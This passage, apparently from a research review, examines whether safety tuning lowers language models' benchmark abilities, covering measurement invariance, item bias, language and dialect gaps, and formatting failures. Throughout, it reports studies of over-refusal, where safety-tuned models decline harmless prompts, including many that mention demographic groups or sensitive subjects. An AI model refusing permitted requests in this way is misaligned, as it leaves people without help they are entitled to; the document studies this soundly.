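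*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) uses the conventional cut-offs of at least 0.95 for CFI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA. From one level of invariance to the next, researchers often accept a fall of up to 0.01 in CFI and a rise of up to 0.015 in RMSEA. Some accept larger changes when testing loadings, such as the 0.02 in CFI and 0.03 in RMSEA allowed in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026).

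A survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), shows how the procedure works:

| Level | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.982 | | 0.083 |
| Metric | 0.980 | −0.002 | 0.071 |
| Scalar | 0.965 | −0.015 | 0.081 |
| Strict | 0.940 | −0.025 | 0.094 |

The loadings passed, but the intercepts failed on CFI, so the countries' average levels of support can't be safely compared. The rise in RMSEA for the intercepts was within the usual limit, however. When the researchers treated support for lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate attitudes, CFI fell by only 0.009 and the intercepts narrowly passed. The intercept result therefore depended on both the fit measure and the number of attitudes modelled.

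Small changes in fit mean little if the formula fits badly to begin with. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) concludes that its questionnaire has scalar invariance because CFI never changed by more than 0.002, but CFI started at only about 0.90. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues hold that the formula must fit acceptably within each group before it is worth comparing groups.

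### Unequal intercepts and partial invariance

An item with a lower intercept for tuned models is harder for them at every level of ability, which is called uniform differential item functioning (DIF). If the item's loading differs between tuned and untuned models, the DIF is non-uniform. A 2026 dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, describes DIF as a failure of invariance in a single item.

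When only some intercepts differ, researchers can accept partial invariance. They let those intercepts vary between groups, keep the rest equal, and use the equal ones to estimate the change in ability. The manual for the statistics program JMP (2026) describes this as relaxing some constraints to improve the fit.

Suppose a group of models takes four subtests before and after tuning, and each unit of ability is worth 10 points on every subtest. Two different accounts fit the average scores equally well:

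| Subtest | Before | After | Intercept change if ability fell by 0.5 | Intercept change if ability rose by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 60 | 55 | 0 | −10 |
| Biology | 60 | 55 | 0 | −10 |
| Maths | 60 | 65 | +10 | 0 |
| Coding | 60 | 65 | +10 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | | |

With all intercepts held equal, the estimated change in ability is zero and the formula fits badly, a sign that something has shifted. Freeing the maths and coding intercepts implies that the models lost ability but got better at something else those subtests reward. Freeing the history and biology intercepts instead implies that ability rose while those two subtests became harder. Choosing between these two accounts is the same problem as choosing anchor items for DIF. It can't be done from the scores alone, but reading the answers might settle it. If the maths and coding gains consist of correct answers that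 the scoring rule used to reject for their format, a loss of ability is more plausible.

### Ranking models and measuring ability

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues first argued in July 2025 that we shouldn't assume invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing, across language models tuned to different degrees on different data. By their count, MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law could raise its average considerably. They think it would be absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

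The example is about how much each subject counts in the average. A test of invariance would check whether the law questions measure legal knowledge differently after tuning, and the example doesn't show that they do. The argument is a good reason to run the test, but it isn't evidence that a benchmark would fail it.

The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. If a tuned model gets fewer answers right than its reference model, it did worse on those questions under that scoring rule, whatever the score measures. A claim about how much knowledge it lost, however, requires measurement invariance. The paper also cites evidence that rankings carry over reliably to new test sets only when the models were trained on the same data, and a reference model and its tuned version were not.

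Even full invariance might not be enough for a developer to compare a single model's scores before and after tuning. *Person Comparison Invariance* (2026) notes that invariance research has mostly dealt with group averages, and that scalar or strict invariance may not justify conclusions about individuals from their observed scores.

### How many abilities does HarmBench measure?

A single score has a clear meaning only if one ability accounts for the answers. Stewart and colleagues tested this on the HarmBench results from their DIF analysis. They held out a fifth of the results, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and used each model to predict the held-out results. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The last column converts each log-loss back into a typical value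 of p.

| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability; items differ in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability; difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability; difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities; difficulty and discrimination | 0.258 | 77% |

The three abilities correspond to HarmBench's three types of item: direct, contextual and copyright requests. The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the benefit of using three abilities, because the one-ability model with two item properties (0.470) did worse than the simpler one with difficulty alone (0.322). The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, and the three-ability model still did better on all five random splits of the data.

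The copyright items stand out most, because ability on them correlated at 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two abilities, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised, while the other items depend on whether it refuses. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293).

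Safety tuning could therefore make a model refuse more direct requests and reproduce more protected text without changing its HarmBench score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar problem across eight safety benchmarks, where a single-factor model fit poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, more than five times the usual limit. Both results show that a single score is not enough, but because they come from mixed pools of models, they don't show whether tuning changes what the score measures.

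### Types of tuning on a public leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing base and tuned models. It analyses more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its formula gives each model one general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark, so two models with identical scores on all six can still have different abilities. It then estimates how each ability varies with the type of tuning, adjusting for model size and submitter.

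Models listed with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that this could be an alignment tax. For models labelled as chat models, a category that includes RLHF and DPO, the differences were reversed (−0.84 for IFEval and +0.52 for MuSR). The two labels overlap, the tuning information came from the leaderboard's own records, and the MuSR estimates were much less stable than those for IFEval. The pattern therefore suggests but does not show that tuning caused the differences.

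The study also assumes invariance instead of testing it, because it uses the same difficulty and discrimination for each item across all types of tuning. If instruction-tuned models gave correct MuSR answers in a form that the scoring rule rejected, the analysis would record a loss of reasoning ability.

### Why the formal test is hard to run

Benchmarks usually have more items than there are models with results. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, with 72 models and 1,055 problems. Standard factor analysis uses the correlations between items, which cannot all be estimated separately when there are fewer models than items. Stewart and colleagues did not attempt multi-group IRT on HarmBench because they had few models from each developer. Developers could analyse 20 subject scores instead of 1,000 items, but would then miss changes within a subject.

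Related models, including each tuned model and its reference model, cause the same problems here as in IRT and DIF analysis. Hardy and colleagues warn that related models also skew the results towards the largest model families.

Saturated items are also hard to analyse. In the safety suite that includes HarmBench, models passed 92 to 94% of the items on three other tests of harmful requests, so Stewart and colleagues could not analyse those tests in the same way. If every reference model passes an item, the results don't vary and researchers cannot estimate the item's loading. As with IRT, they would have to count the tuned models' failures on that item separately.

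A good fit can also mislead. When Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, their more flexible formulas still fitted well. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested 17 models and argues that language models do not meet the assumptions of factor analysis at all.

In 2023, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected 100 completed questionnaires in each set-up by having the models play different characters. The standard five-trait structure fit the answers too poorly for a multi-group test, with a CFI of 0.24 to 0.58. People's answers to a similar questionnaire reached only 0.71, also below the cut-off, so the questionnaires account for part of the poor fit. The models' answers still scored 0.70 or higher on the usual measures of reliability, so consistent answers do not guarantee that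 a test measures what its designers intended.

### Simpler checks

Researchers with too few models for a full test can run a factor analysis on each group separately and compare the loadings. Tucker's congruence coefficient does this with one number:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum \lambda_i \lambda'_i}{\sqrt{\sum \lambda_i^2 \sum \lambda_i'^2}}.$$

Here λ and λ′ are an item's loadings in the two analyses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats a φ of 0.95 or more as a sign that two factors are equivalent. This standard is lenient because φ can stay high when loadings fall. If four items have loadings of 0.8 before tuning and two of them drop to 0.4 afterwards, φ is still 0.949. If all four drop to 0.4, φ is 1. The coefficient also leaves out intercepts, so it would miss uniform DIF.

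Another option is to estimate item properties separately and check whether the items keep their order. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* does this for about 100 models on translated maths questions. Agreement across languages, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same order in every language), was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. If tuning has a similar effect, loadings would be less stable than intercepts, and checking difficulty alone would miss most of the change.

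Developers with only one pair of models can vary the prompt. The dissertation on non-invariance treats prompt formats as groups. It found that, across five open models and 6,005 prompt configurations, scores depended strongly on the prompt, more so for some models than for others. If the gap between a reference model and its tuned version shrinks or reverses when only the format changes, as it did on GSM8K, the gap under any one format is a poor measure of lost knowledge. A gap that stays the same across formats is better evidence, though a model that refuses under every format would also produce one.

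## Do some languages and groups of users lose more than others?

Models often serve some languages and groups worse than others, but there is little evidence that safety tuning widens these gaps. The most direct study found a larger capability loss outside English in two of four models, almost no difference in a third and a smaller loss in the fourth. In a small model safety-tuned for the study, the loss was largest in English. Most studies of dialects and demographic groups tested models only after tuning, so they can't show what tuning changed.

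### Existing gaps and widening gaps

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili serves Swahili speakers worse. Safety tuning may have nothing to do with it, since the model probably saw far less Swahili in pretraining. To find out whether tuning widened the gap, researchers need both groups' scores before and after. They subtract the change in a comparison group, *c*, from the change in the group of interest, *g*:

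$$(\text{after}_g - \text{before}_g) - (\text{after}_c - \text{before}_c).$$

This is called a difference-in-differences. In all three of these invented cases, Swahili speakers end up well behind English speakers, but tuning widened the gap in only two:

| | English | Swahili | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose equally | 80% → 78% | 60% → 58% | 0 |
| Swahili loses more | 80% → 78% | 60% → 52% | −6 |
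| Swahili gains less | 80% → 86% | 60% → 62% | −4 |

In the last case Swahili speakers fell behind without losing anything, so developers also need to look at each group's own change.

Which language loses more can depend on whether the loss is measured in accuracy or error rate. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90% in English and from 60% to 55% in another language, both lose 5 points, but the error rate doubles in English and rises by only an eighth in the other language. The difference-in-differences is also noisy because it combines four scores, one before and one after fine-tuning in each language. With 250 items per language, if 10% of results change in each, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a difference smaller than 5.5 points could be chance.

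### The cost of safety in six languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four released models with versions of them whose refusal behaviour had been removed. They used 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. They took 100 prompts each from the benchmarks XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

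GPT-5-mini then judged which version's answer to each prompt was more helpful. The safety cost is the weighted share of comparisons that the version without refusals won, counting ties as half. A safety cost of 50% means neither version was more helpful on average. Each safety cost already compares a model with and without its refusal behaviour, so subtracting the English value gives a form of difference-in-differences.

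| Safety cost (%) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |
| Average gap to English | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

The paper concludes that non-English users consistently lose more, but only the results for Gemma and Qwen2.5 support this. With 300 prompts per language, chance could produce a difference of up to about 8 points between two languages, so none of Llama's gaps in the table can be clearly distinguished from chance. The paper also reports a loss of 60.4% for Llama in French. French has more training text than most languages, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain this loss.

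Outright refusals account for only part of the extra cost. For Gemma, the table below compares the average of the five other languages with English:

| Benchmark | Extra refusals (points) | Extra safety cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | +1.0 | +14.3 |
| OR-Bench | +5.8 | +19.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | +20.0 | +24.0 |

Even if every extra refusal added a full point to the gap, refusals would explain only about 9 of Gemma's 19 points and 5 of Qwen2.5's 11, so at least half of the gap in both models comes from something else. When both versions answered, the judge's reasons mostly concerned how practical and complete the answers were. The judge may partly have been rewarding length, because Gemma's gap shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0 when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length.

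The judge's choices agreed reasonably well with those of three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese. When the judge and the speaker both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93% of the time.

### Does the comparison isolate safety tuning?

Removing a model's refusal behaviour does not restore the model as it was before safety tuning. Safety tuning may also have changed its tone, level of detail or knowledge, and those changes could remain. Removing refusals can also damage the model. Gemma's average on a set of multilingual tests fell from 66.0% to 62.2%. This may be one reason why the judge usually preferred the original versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5 in all six languages. The figures therefore show an uneven effect across languages, but no net loss of helpfulness in any of them for these two models.

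The damage to Gemma, the comparison model, does not seem to explain the gap between languages. Gemma lost 2.5 points in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other five languages. A weaker comparison model wins less often, so Gemma's larger drop outside English would make the measured loss in those languages look smaller.

Yoon and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 300 everyday requests that should not trigger safety behaviour. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, at −0.1 points, and Gemma's fell to 6.2 points. About a third of Gemma's gap may therefore be unrelated to safety.

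The removal was far from complete for Llama. The altered version gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful English prompts, compared with 66 to 84% for the other three models. Llama's small gap may mean only that its two versions behaved alike.

The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of safety tuning by training two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. One copy also received 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages, while the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The safety cost was 57.9% in English but 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because the small models often wrote garbled text in it.

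In this experiment, English speakers got less helpful answers from the safety-trained copy, while speakers of the other four languages got more helpful ones. The larger Qwen3 model showed the same pattern, which is some evidence that removing refusals is a usable substitute for a real reference model. The result does not confirm the larger non-English loss in Gemma and Qwen2.5, and it comes from one training run in one model family.

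Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's pattern to safety behaviour that activates less outside English. Their results on harmful prompts give this explanation little support, because the released Qwen3 model gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

Alignment fine-tuning as a whole can improve or harm a model's performance in languages other than English, depending on the data. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested seven-billion-parameter models before and after alignment fine-tuning. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages. On a second test, where models had to find an answer in a passage, Tülu 2 improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six.

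Tülu's developers meant it to be an English model, but about 13% of its instruction data was in other languages. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. All four chat models got worse at finding answers in Bengali, by 0.8 to 12.7%. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples and Zephyr's contained none. The multilingual losses that Thede and colleagues measured also varied widely between models.

### Questions whose difficulty changes with the language

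*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* applies DIF analysis to individual questions, with languages as the groups. The researchers gave 102 models MGSM's 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a 400-question version of MMLU in seven. They compared each language with English.

As anchors, they chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages (63 on MGSM). They used these to put each language on the same scale as English, then tested the remaining items (187 on MGSM) for DIF with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On average, 48.3% of the MGSM items and 31.8% of the MMLU items had DIF. On MMLU, the share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average MGSM item shifted by 1.14 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 24% or 76%.

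An item with a stable difficulty ranking may still be a poor anchor. If it became harder in all ten translations, its rank would differ only in English, so it could still look stable. The paper's two measures of stability also give conflicting results for science. Difficulty rankings were more consistent between languages for science and medicine than for other subjects, yet science, technology and maths had the highest share of items with DIF (45%), and humanities had the lowest (24%).

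The researchers tested each model at only one stage, after instruction tuning. The items with DIF may have been harder in Swahili since pretraining, or tuning may have made them harder. They may also be badly translated.

### Translation errors that look like lost ability

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports many such errors in MGSM, although professional translators produced it. In one problem, the English question is how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German question is how many are. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Fixing the scoring rule, which misread French number formats, raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added 8.4. The English score also rose by 2 points, leaving a gap of 1.2.

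Some gaps remained after the corrections, with Gemma 3 12B scoring 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili. The DIF study used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so some of the DIF it found may reflect real weaknesses in a language. Errors in MGSM could also account for some of it.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much translation errors lower scores on machine-translated benchmarks covering 20 European languages. They used four language models to mark errors and compared eight other models' results on the same questions in English and in translation. The eight models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when a translation had a marked error, after adjusting for whether they had solved the English version. One of the four error-marking models found errors in 63%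 of the translated results, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points. Correcting for these errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models, so the penalty seems similar for all of them.

A low score in another language may reflect faulty reasoning or missing knowledge rather than poor understanding of that language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that most errors on two kinds of multilingual benchmark had these causes. If a model's maths score falls in Thai after tuning, developers should check whether it fell in English too.

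### Adding a before-and-after comparison

If a translation error costs a model the same before and after tuning, it cancels out in a difference-in-differences. The DIF study could become a test for tuning losses in this way if researchers gave the same items, in every language, to many pairs of reference and tuned models. For pair *p*, item *i* and language *l*, the earlier formula for pairs of models gains two terms, *d* and *e*:

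$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_{pl} - b_i + d_{il} + T(\beta_{pl} + c_i + e_{il}).$$

As before, *b* is the item's difficulty, *T* is 1 for the tuned model, and *c* is the extra effect of tuning on the item that all languages share. Each language now has its own starting ability θ and general change in ability β. The new term *d* is how much easier the item was in language *l* than in English before tuning, and *e* is the extra effect of tuning on the item in language *l* alone. Both are zero for English.

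Suppose overall ability is equal in the two languages and tuning does not change it. Two items could then look like this:

| | English | Swahili | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 80% → 80% | 50% → 50% | −1.39 | 0 |
| Item B | 80% → 80% | 80% → 50% | 0 | −1.39 |

Researchers who tested only the tuned models would find the same DIF in both items. Adding the reference models shows that item A was always harder in Swahili, perhaps because of a bad translation, while tuning made item B harder. A loss across the whole language would appear as a larger fall in β for Swahili than for English. To measure it, researchers would again need anchors or a similar assumption, such as a median *e* of zero in each language.

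Translation errors do not cancel out of a before-and-after comparison if tuning changes how a model responds to them. In one MGSM problem, the German version has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", and most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it anyway. A tuned model that read questions more literally might fail the problem, even though its maths and German were as good as before.

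Harmless prompts that sound harmful are especially sensitive to translation. Half of the XSTest prompts in Yoon and colleagues' study depend on figurative language or words with two meanings. If the translator chooses a more violent word for "kill", the refusing version may decline while the other still answers, which raises the safety cost. Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations about 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but they did not rate whether each prompt sounded as dangerous as the original.

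### Dialects of English

Ryan and colleagues provide before-and-after results for three varieties of English. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other has to guess it. The model read each transcript up to the correct guess and then made its own. Before tuning, Mistral 7B guessed about 8% of the words in each variety. Two models that other developers had built from it by supervised fine-tuning improved by these amounts:

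| Gain in accuracy (points) | US | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

No group lost accuracy after instruction tuning, but accuracy rose less for Indian English than for US English, by 14 points in the first model and 16 in the second. The preference training that followed had a much smaller effect. The gap may have been small before tuning because a base model that can barely do the task will score badly in every dialect, so tuning may have revealed a difference that was already there. Because the tuning was for general instruction following, the results are also little evidence about safety tuning.

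More recent work confirms that dialect gaps persist but does not show when they arise. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine small instruction-tuned models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Their accuracy was 3.1 points lower in AAVE. The AAVE text was also harder for nine base models from the same families to predict, so part of the gap probably predates alignment fine-tuning.

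Yang then tested ten reward models, which could introduce a bias during RLHF. On average, they favoured standard English on algorithm problems and African American Vernacular English on logic and planning problems, though both effects were small. Yang trained no models, so the study can't show how much any training stage contributes to the accuracy gap.

Rewriting text in another dialect can change its meaning, just as translation can. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checked for this by translating posts from African American English into standard English and back, then keeping only those for which a model gave the original and the back-translated version the same sentiment label. Between 82 and 95% of the disagreement between dialects remained, so translation explains only a small part of it. Comparing a reference model and a tuned model on the posts that were kept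 would show whether tuning had increased the disagreement.

### Questions that mention demographic groups

In 2024, Ung, Sun and colleagues, in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, proposed a measure for uneven losses:

$$\text{biased forgetting} = \text{forgetting for the group} - \text{forgetting overall}.$$

Biased forgetting is a group's loss in accuracy minus the overall loss, which makes it a difference-in-differences. Researchers trained Llama 2 7B to recognise toxic statements, then trained it on common-sense questions. In the worst case, its accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by about 38 points overall and by 48 on statements about Muslims, a biased forgetting of 10. With 13 groups, the largest loss will usually be above average by chance, but statements about Muslims had the largest loss with all three follow-up tasks the researchers tried.

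However, that experiment measured how later training erodes safety tuning. When the researchers put the safety task second, the change in accuracy on the earlier science and common-sense questions ranged from a 1-point gain to a 17-point loss. They did not break these results down by group. Also, the groups were the people mentioned in the statements, who may not be the people using the model.

Later studies found that safety-tuned models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they mention a group. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit of safety behaviour, reports that Llama 3 8B refused 2.8% of the prompts in the BOLD benchmark, all of which are harmless.

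The refusal rate can be far higher on sensitive subjects. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to play different women and answer a survey about abortion. It refused for 8.1% of the White characters and 75.0% of those whose race was listed as "Other". Some refusals mentioned that the character was a minor, so race may not be the only reason for the gap.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on questions where group differences can matter, such as whether a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the original model refused 34.3% of the time. Further training on explanations of when group differences matter reduced the refusal rate to 3.0%.

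Pan and colleagues argue that safety tuning makes models ignore group differences, but their results on a separate classification task suggest the opposite. Llama 3 8B classed 89% of prompts as requiring attention to group differences, when only 50% did. The researchers also had no version of the model from before safety tuning, so the 34.3% could include refusals that other training caused.

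## Is the ability lost, withheld or hidden by formatting?

A tuned model may score lower because it has lost an ability, but also because it refuses to answer, gives the right answer in a form the scoring software can't read, or needs a different prompt. Developers can tell these causes apart by sorting the failed answers, changing the prompt, checking the probability of the correct option and briefly retraining the model. Studies that ran such checks often recovered a large part of the apparent loss, but the retraining experiments mostly used invented facts rather than skills lost in safety tuning.

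### Four causes of a missing answer

Flip counts, IRT, DIF analysis and invariance tests usually start from answers scored right or wrong. A person-fit statistic can flag a model that is holding back, but only by detecting an unlikely pattern of failures. None of these methods can show whether the weights no longer hold the knowledge or whether the model refused, gave an unreadable answer or would have answered under a different prompt.

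A lower benchmark score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model has lost knowledge. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a Qwen model's score on MATH, a competition maths benchmark, fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning, and that 9.1% of the items went from right to wrong. Because 9.1% is more than the net fall of 6.5 points, the paper concludes that the result supports the view that the model forgot knowledge. But the share of lost items is always at least as large as the net fall, whatever the cause, so this comparison is not evidence of forgetting. The paper also suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the model's ability to retrieve its knowledge, which would mean that the knowledge was still there.

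### Sorting the failed answers

The simplest check is to record the type of each failure instead of scoring them all as zero. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models on maths problems, uses four categories: correct, wrong, no readable answer, and no output because of a crash or timeout. A study of safety tuning would also need a category for refusals, because scoring software often can't read those either. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) reports high rates of unreadable answers for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 2 13B. Claude's were refusals to judge, in line with ethical guidelines, while Llama's were long explanations that contained both permitted answers, "good" and "bad".

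Telling refusals apart from other replies requires a clear rule. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it offers only a safe alternative, but not if it gives a real answer with a warning. Garbled or irrelevant replies count as refusals only if they clearly refuse.

A model can lose many points when scoring software cannot find its answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 instruction-tuned models on 15 tasks and asked them to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared the scores from pattern-matching software with the judgements of a large language model, which agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On open-ended maths, Llama 3 70B used the wrong format for over 60% of its answers. The software underestimated the model's accuracy by 30.4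 points, 29.0 of which came from answers the software could not find.

Software can also score an answer incorrectly after finding it. On questions about a passage, Gemma 3 4B almost always used the right format but scored 30.8 points too low. Such errors often arose because the answers were wordier than the answer key. Counting unreadable answers would not reveal this problem, so developers should also recheck a sample of answers marked wrong. The study compared different models rather than one model before and after tuning, but a tuned model that became wordier could seem to lose ability in the same way.

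Formatting is not always the cause, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, counted format failures separately and found that they caused only a minority of the errors.

Refusals of harmless questions can also become very common after safety tuning. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on different numbers of safety examples. Some training sets contained only statements of refusal, and others only the reasons for refusing. These are the shares of harmless XSTest prompts that the model then answered:

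| Safety examples | Trained on refusal statements | Trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% |

All eight versions complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts. The way developers write the safety examples can therefore greatly change how much a model withholds, with little effect on its safety in these tests.

Measuring each model's accuracy only on the items it answers can hide a loss. Suppose the reference model answers all 1,000 items and gets 800 right, while the tuned model refuses 200 and gets 640 of the other 800 right. Both have an accuracy of 80% on the items they answer. But if the reference model got 700 of those same 800 items right, accuracy on them has fallen from 87.5% to 80%. Both models' scores should therefore cover the same items.

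### The nominal response model

Ordinary IRT has room for only two outcomes, but the nominal response model, which Bock published in 1972, allows any number of responses with no natural order. Each response *k* to an item has a baseline appeal *c* and a number *a* that determines how its appeal changes with ability:

$$P(\text{response } k) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}.$$

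"Refused" and "unreadable" can then be responses alongside the answer options. Suppose that, for a model of a given ability, the exponent is 2 for the right answer, 0 for all wrong answers together and −2 for a refusal. Tuning could lower the chance of a right answer by 20 points in two ways:

| | Before tuning | Refusal becomes more appealing | Right answer becomes less appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
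| Right | 86.7% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Wrong | 11.7% | 9.0% | 29.5% |
| Refused | 1.6% | 24.5% | 4.0% |

The two tuned models look the same when responses are scored only as right or wrong. In the nominal response model, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one stay at 7.4 to 1 if only refusals increase, but fall to 2.3 to 1 if the right answer becomes less likely relative to the other responses. This assumes that refusals replace right and wrong answers in proportion. If the tuned model mainly refuses questions it would have answered correctly, the odds will fall even though it has lost no knowledge.

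Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe *Every Wrong Answer Counts* as the first use of Bock's nominal response model on language models. They analysed 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice items. Bock's method correctly predicted a model's preferred option 67.0% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the best method based on right-or-wrong scores. Adding terms for a model's confidence, its preference for certain answer positions and its guessing habits raised this to 70.7%. A model's choice of wrong answer therefore contains information that right-or-wrong scoring discards. But the researchers used only the relative probabilities of the answer options, so their data don't record refusals, and they estimated only one ability for each model.

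In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) first used a two-parameter formula to predict whether a model would decline to respond to a political statement, then used a second formula to describe the opinions it did give. They found that standard models often avoided the subject rather than taking a side. The same approach could give each model one score for willingness to answer and another for ability on a benchmark. The study had 630 replies to each statement, but they came from only six models, far too few to establish how models in general behave.

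A hybrid item response model from physics education would be less suitable for this purpose. It uses a two-parameter formula for the correct answer and the nominal response model for all other responses (*Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, 2024), so a refusal would lower a language model's estimated ability as much as a wrong answer does.

### Changing the prompt

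If a tuned model repeatedly fails a question under one prompt but answers it under another, it still has the ability. Kotha and colleagues argued in 2024 that fine-tuning often has this effect. As Harmon and colleagues summarise their view, fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces rather than erasing its capabilities. One way to write the idea is

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{task, prompt}).$$

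Suppose a model answers 95% of harmless questions and gets 90% of those right, for a score of about 86%. If safety tuning makes it refuse 40% of harmless questions, its score falls to 54%, although it would still get 90% right if it answered them all.

The full GSM8K results from *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* show how much the prompt can matter. They cover eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tested with no worked examples and then with eight. These are four of the pairs:

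| GSM8K score (%) | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama 3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |

Without examples, the base model was ahead in seven of the eight pairs, by up to 32.67 points. With examples, the base and tuned models were each ahead in four pairs, and no gap exceeded 7.35 points. Eight examples are unlikely to teach a 70-billion-parameter model school maths, so the tuned Llama model must already have had most of the ability behind its 33-point rise.

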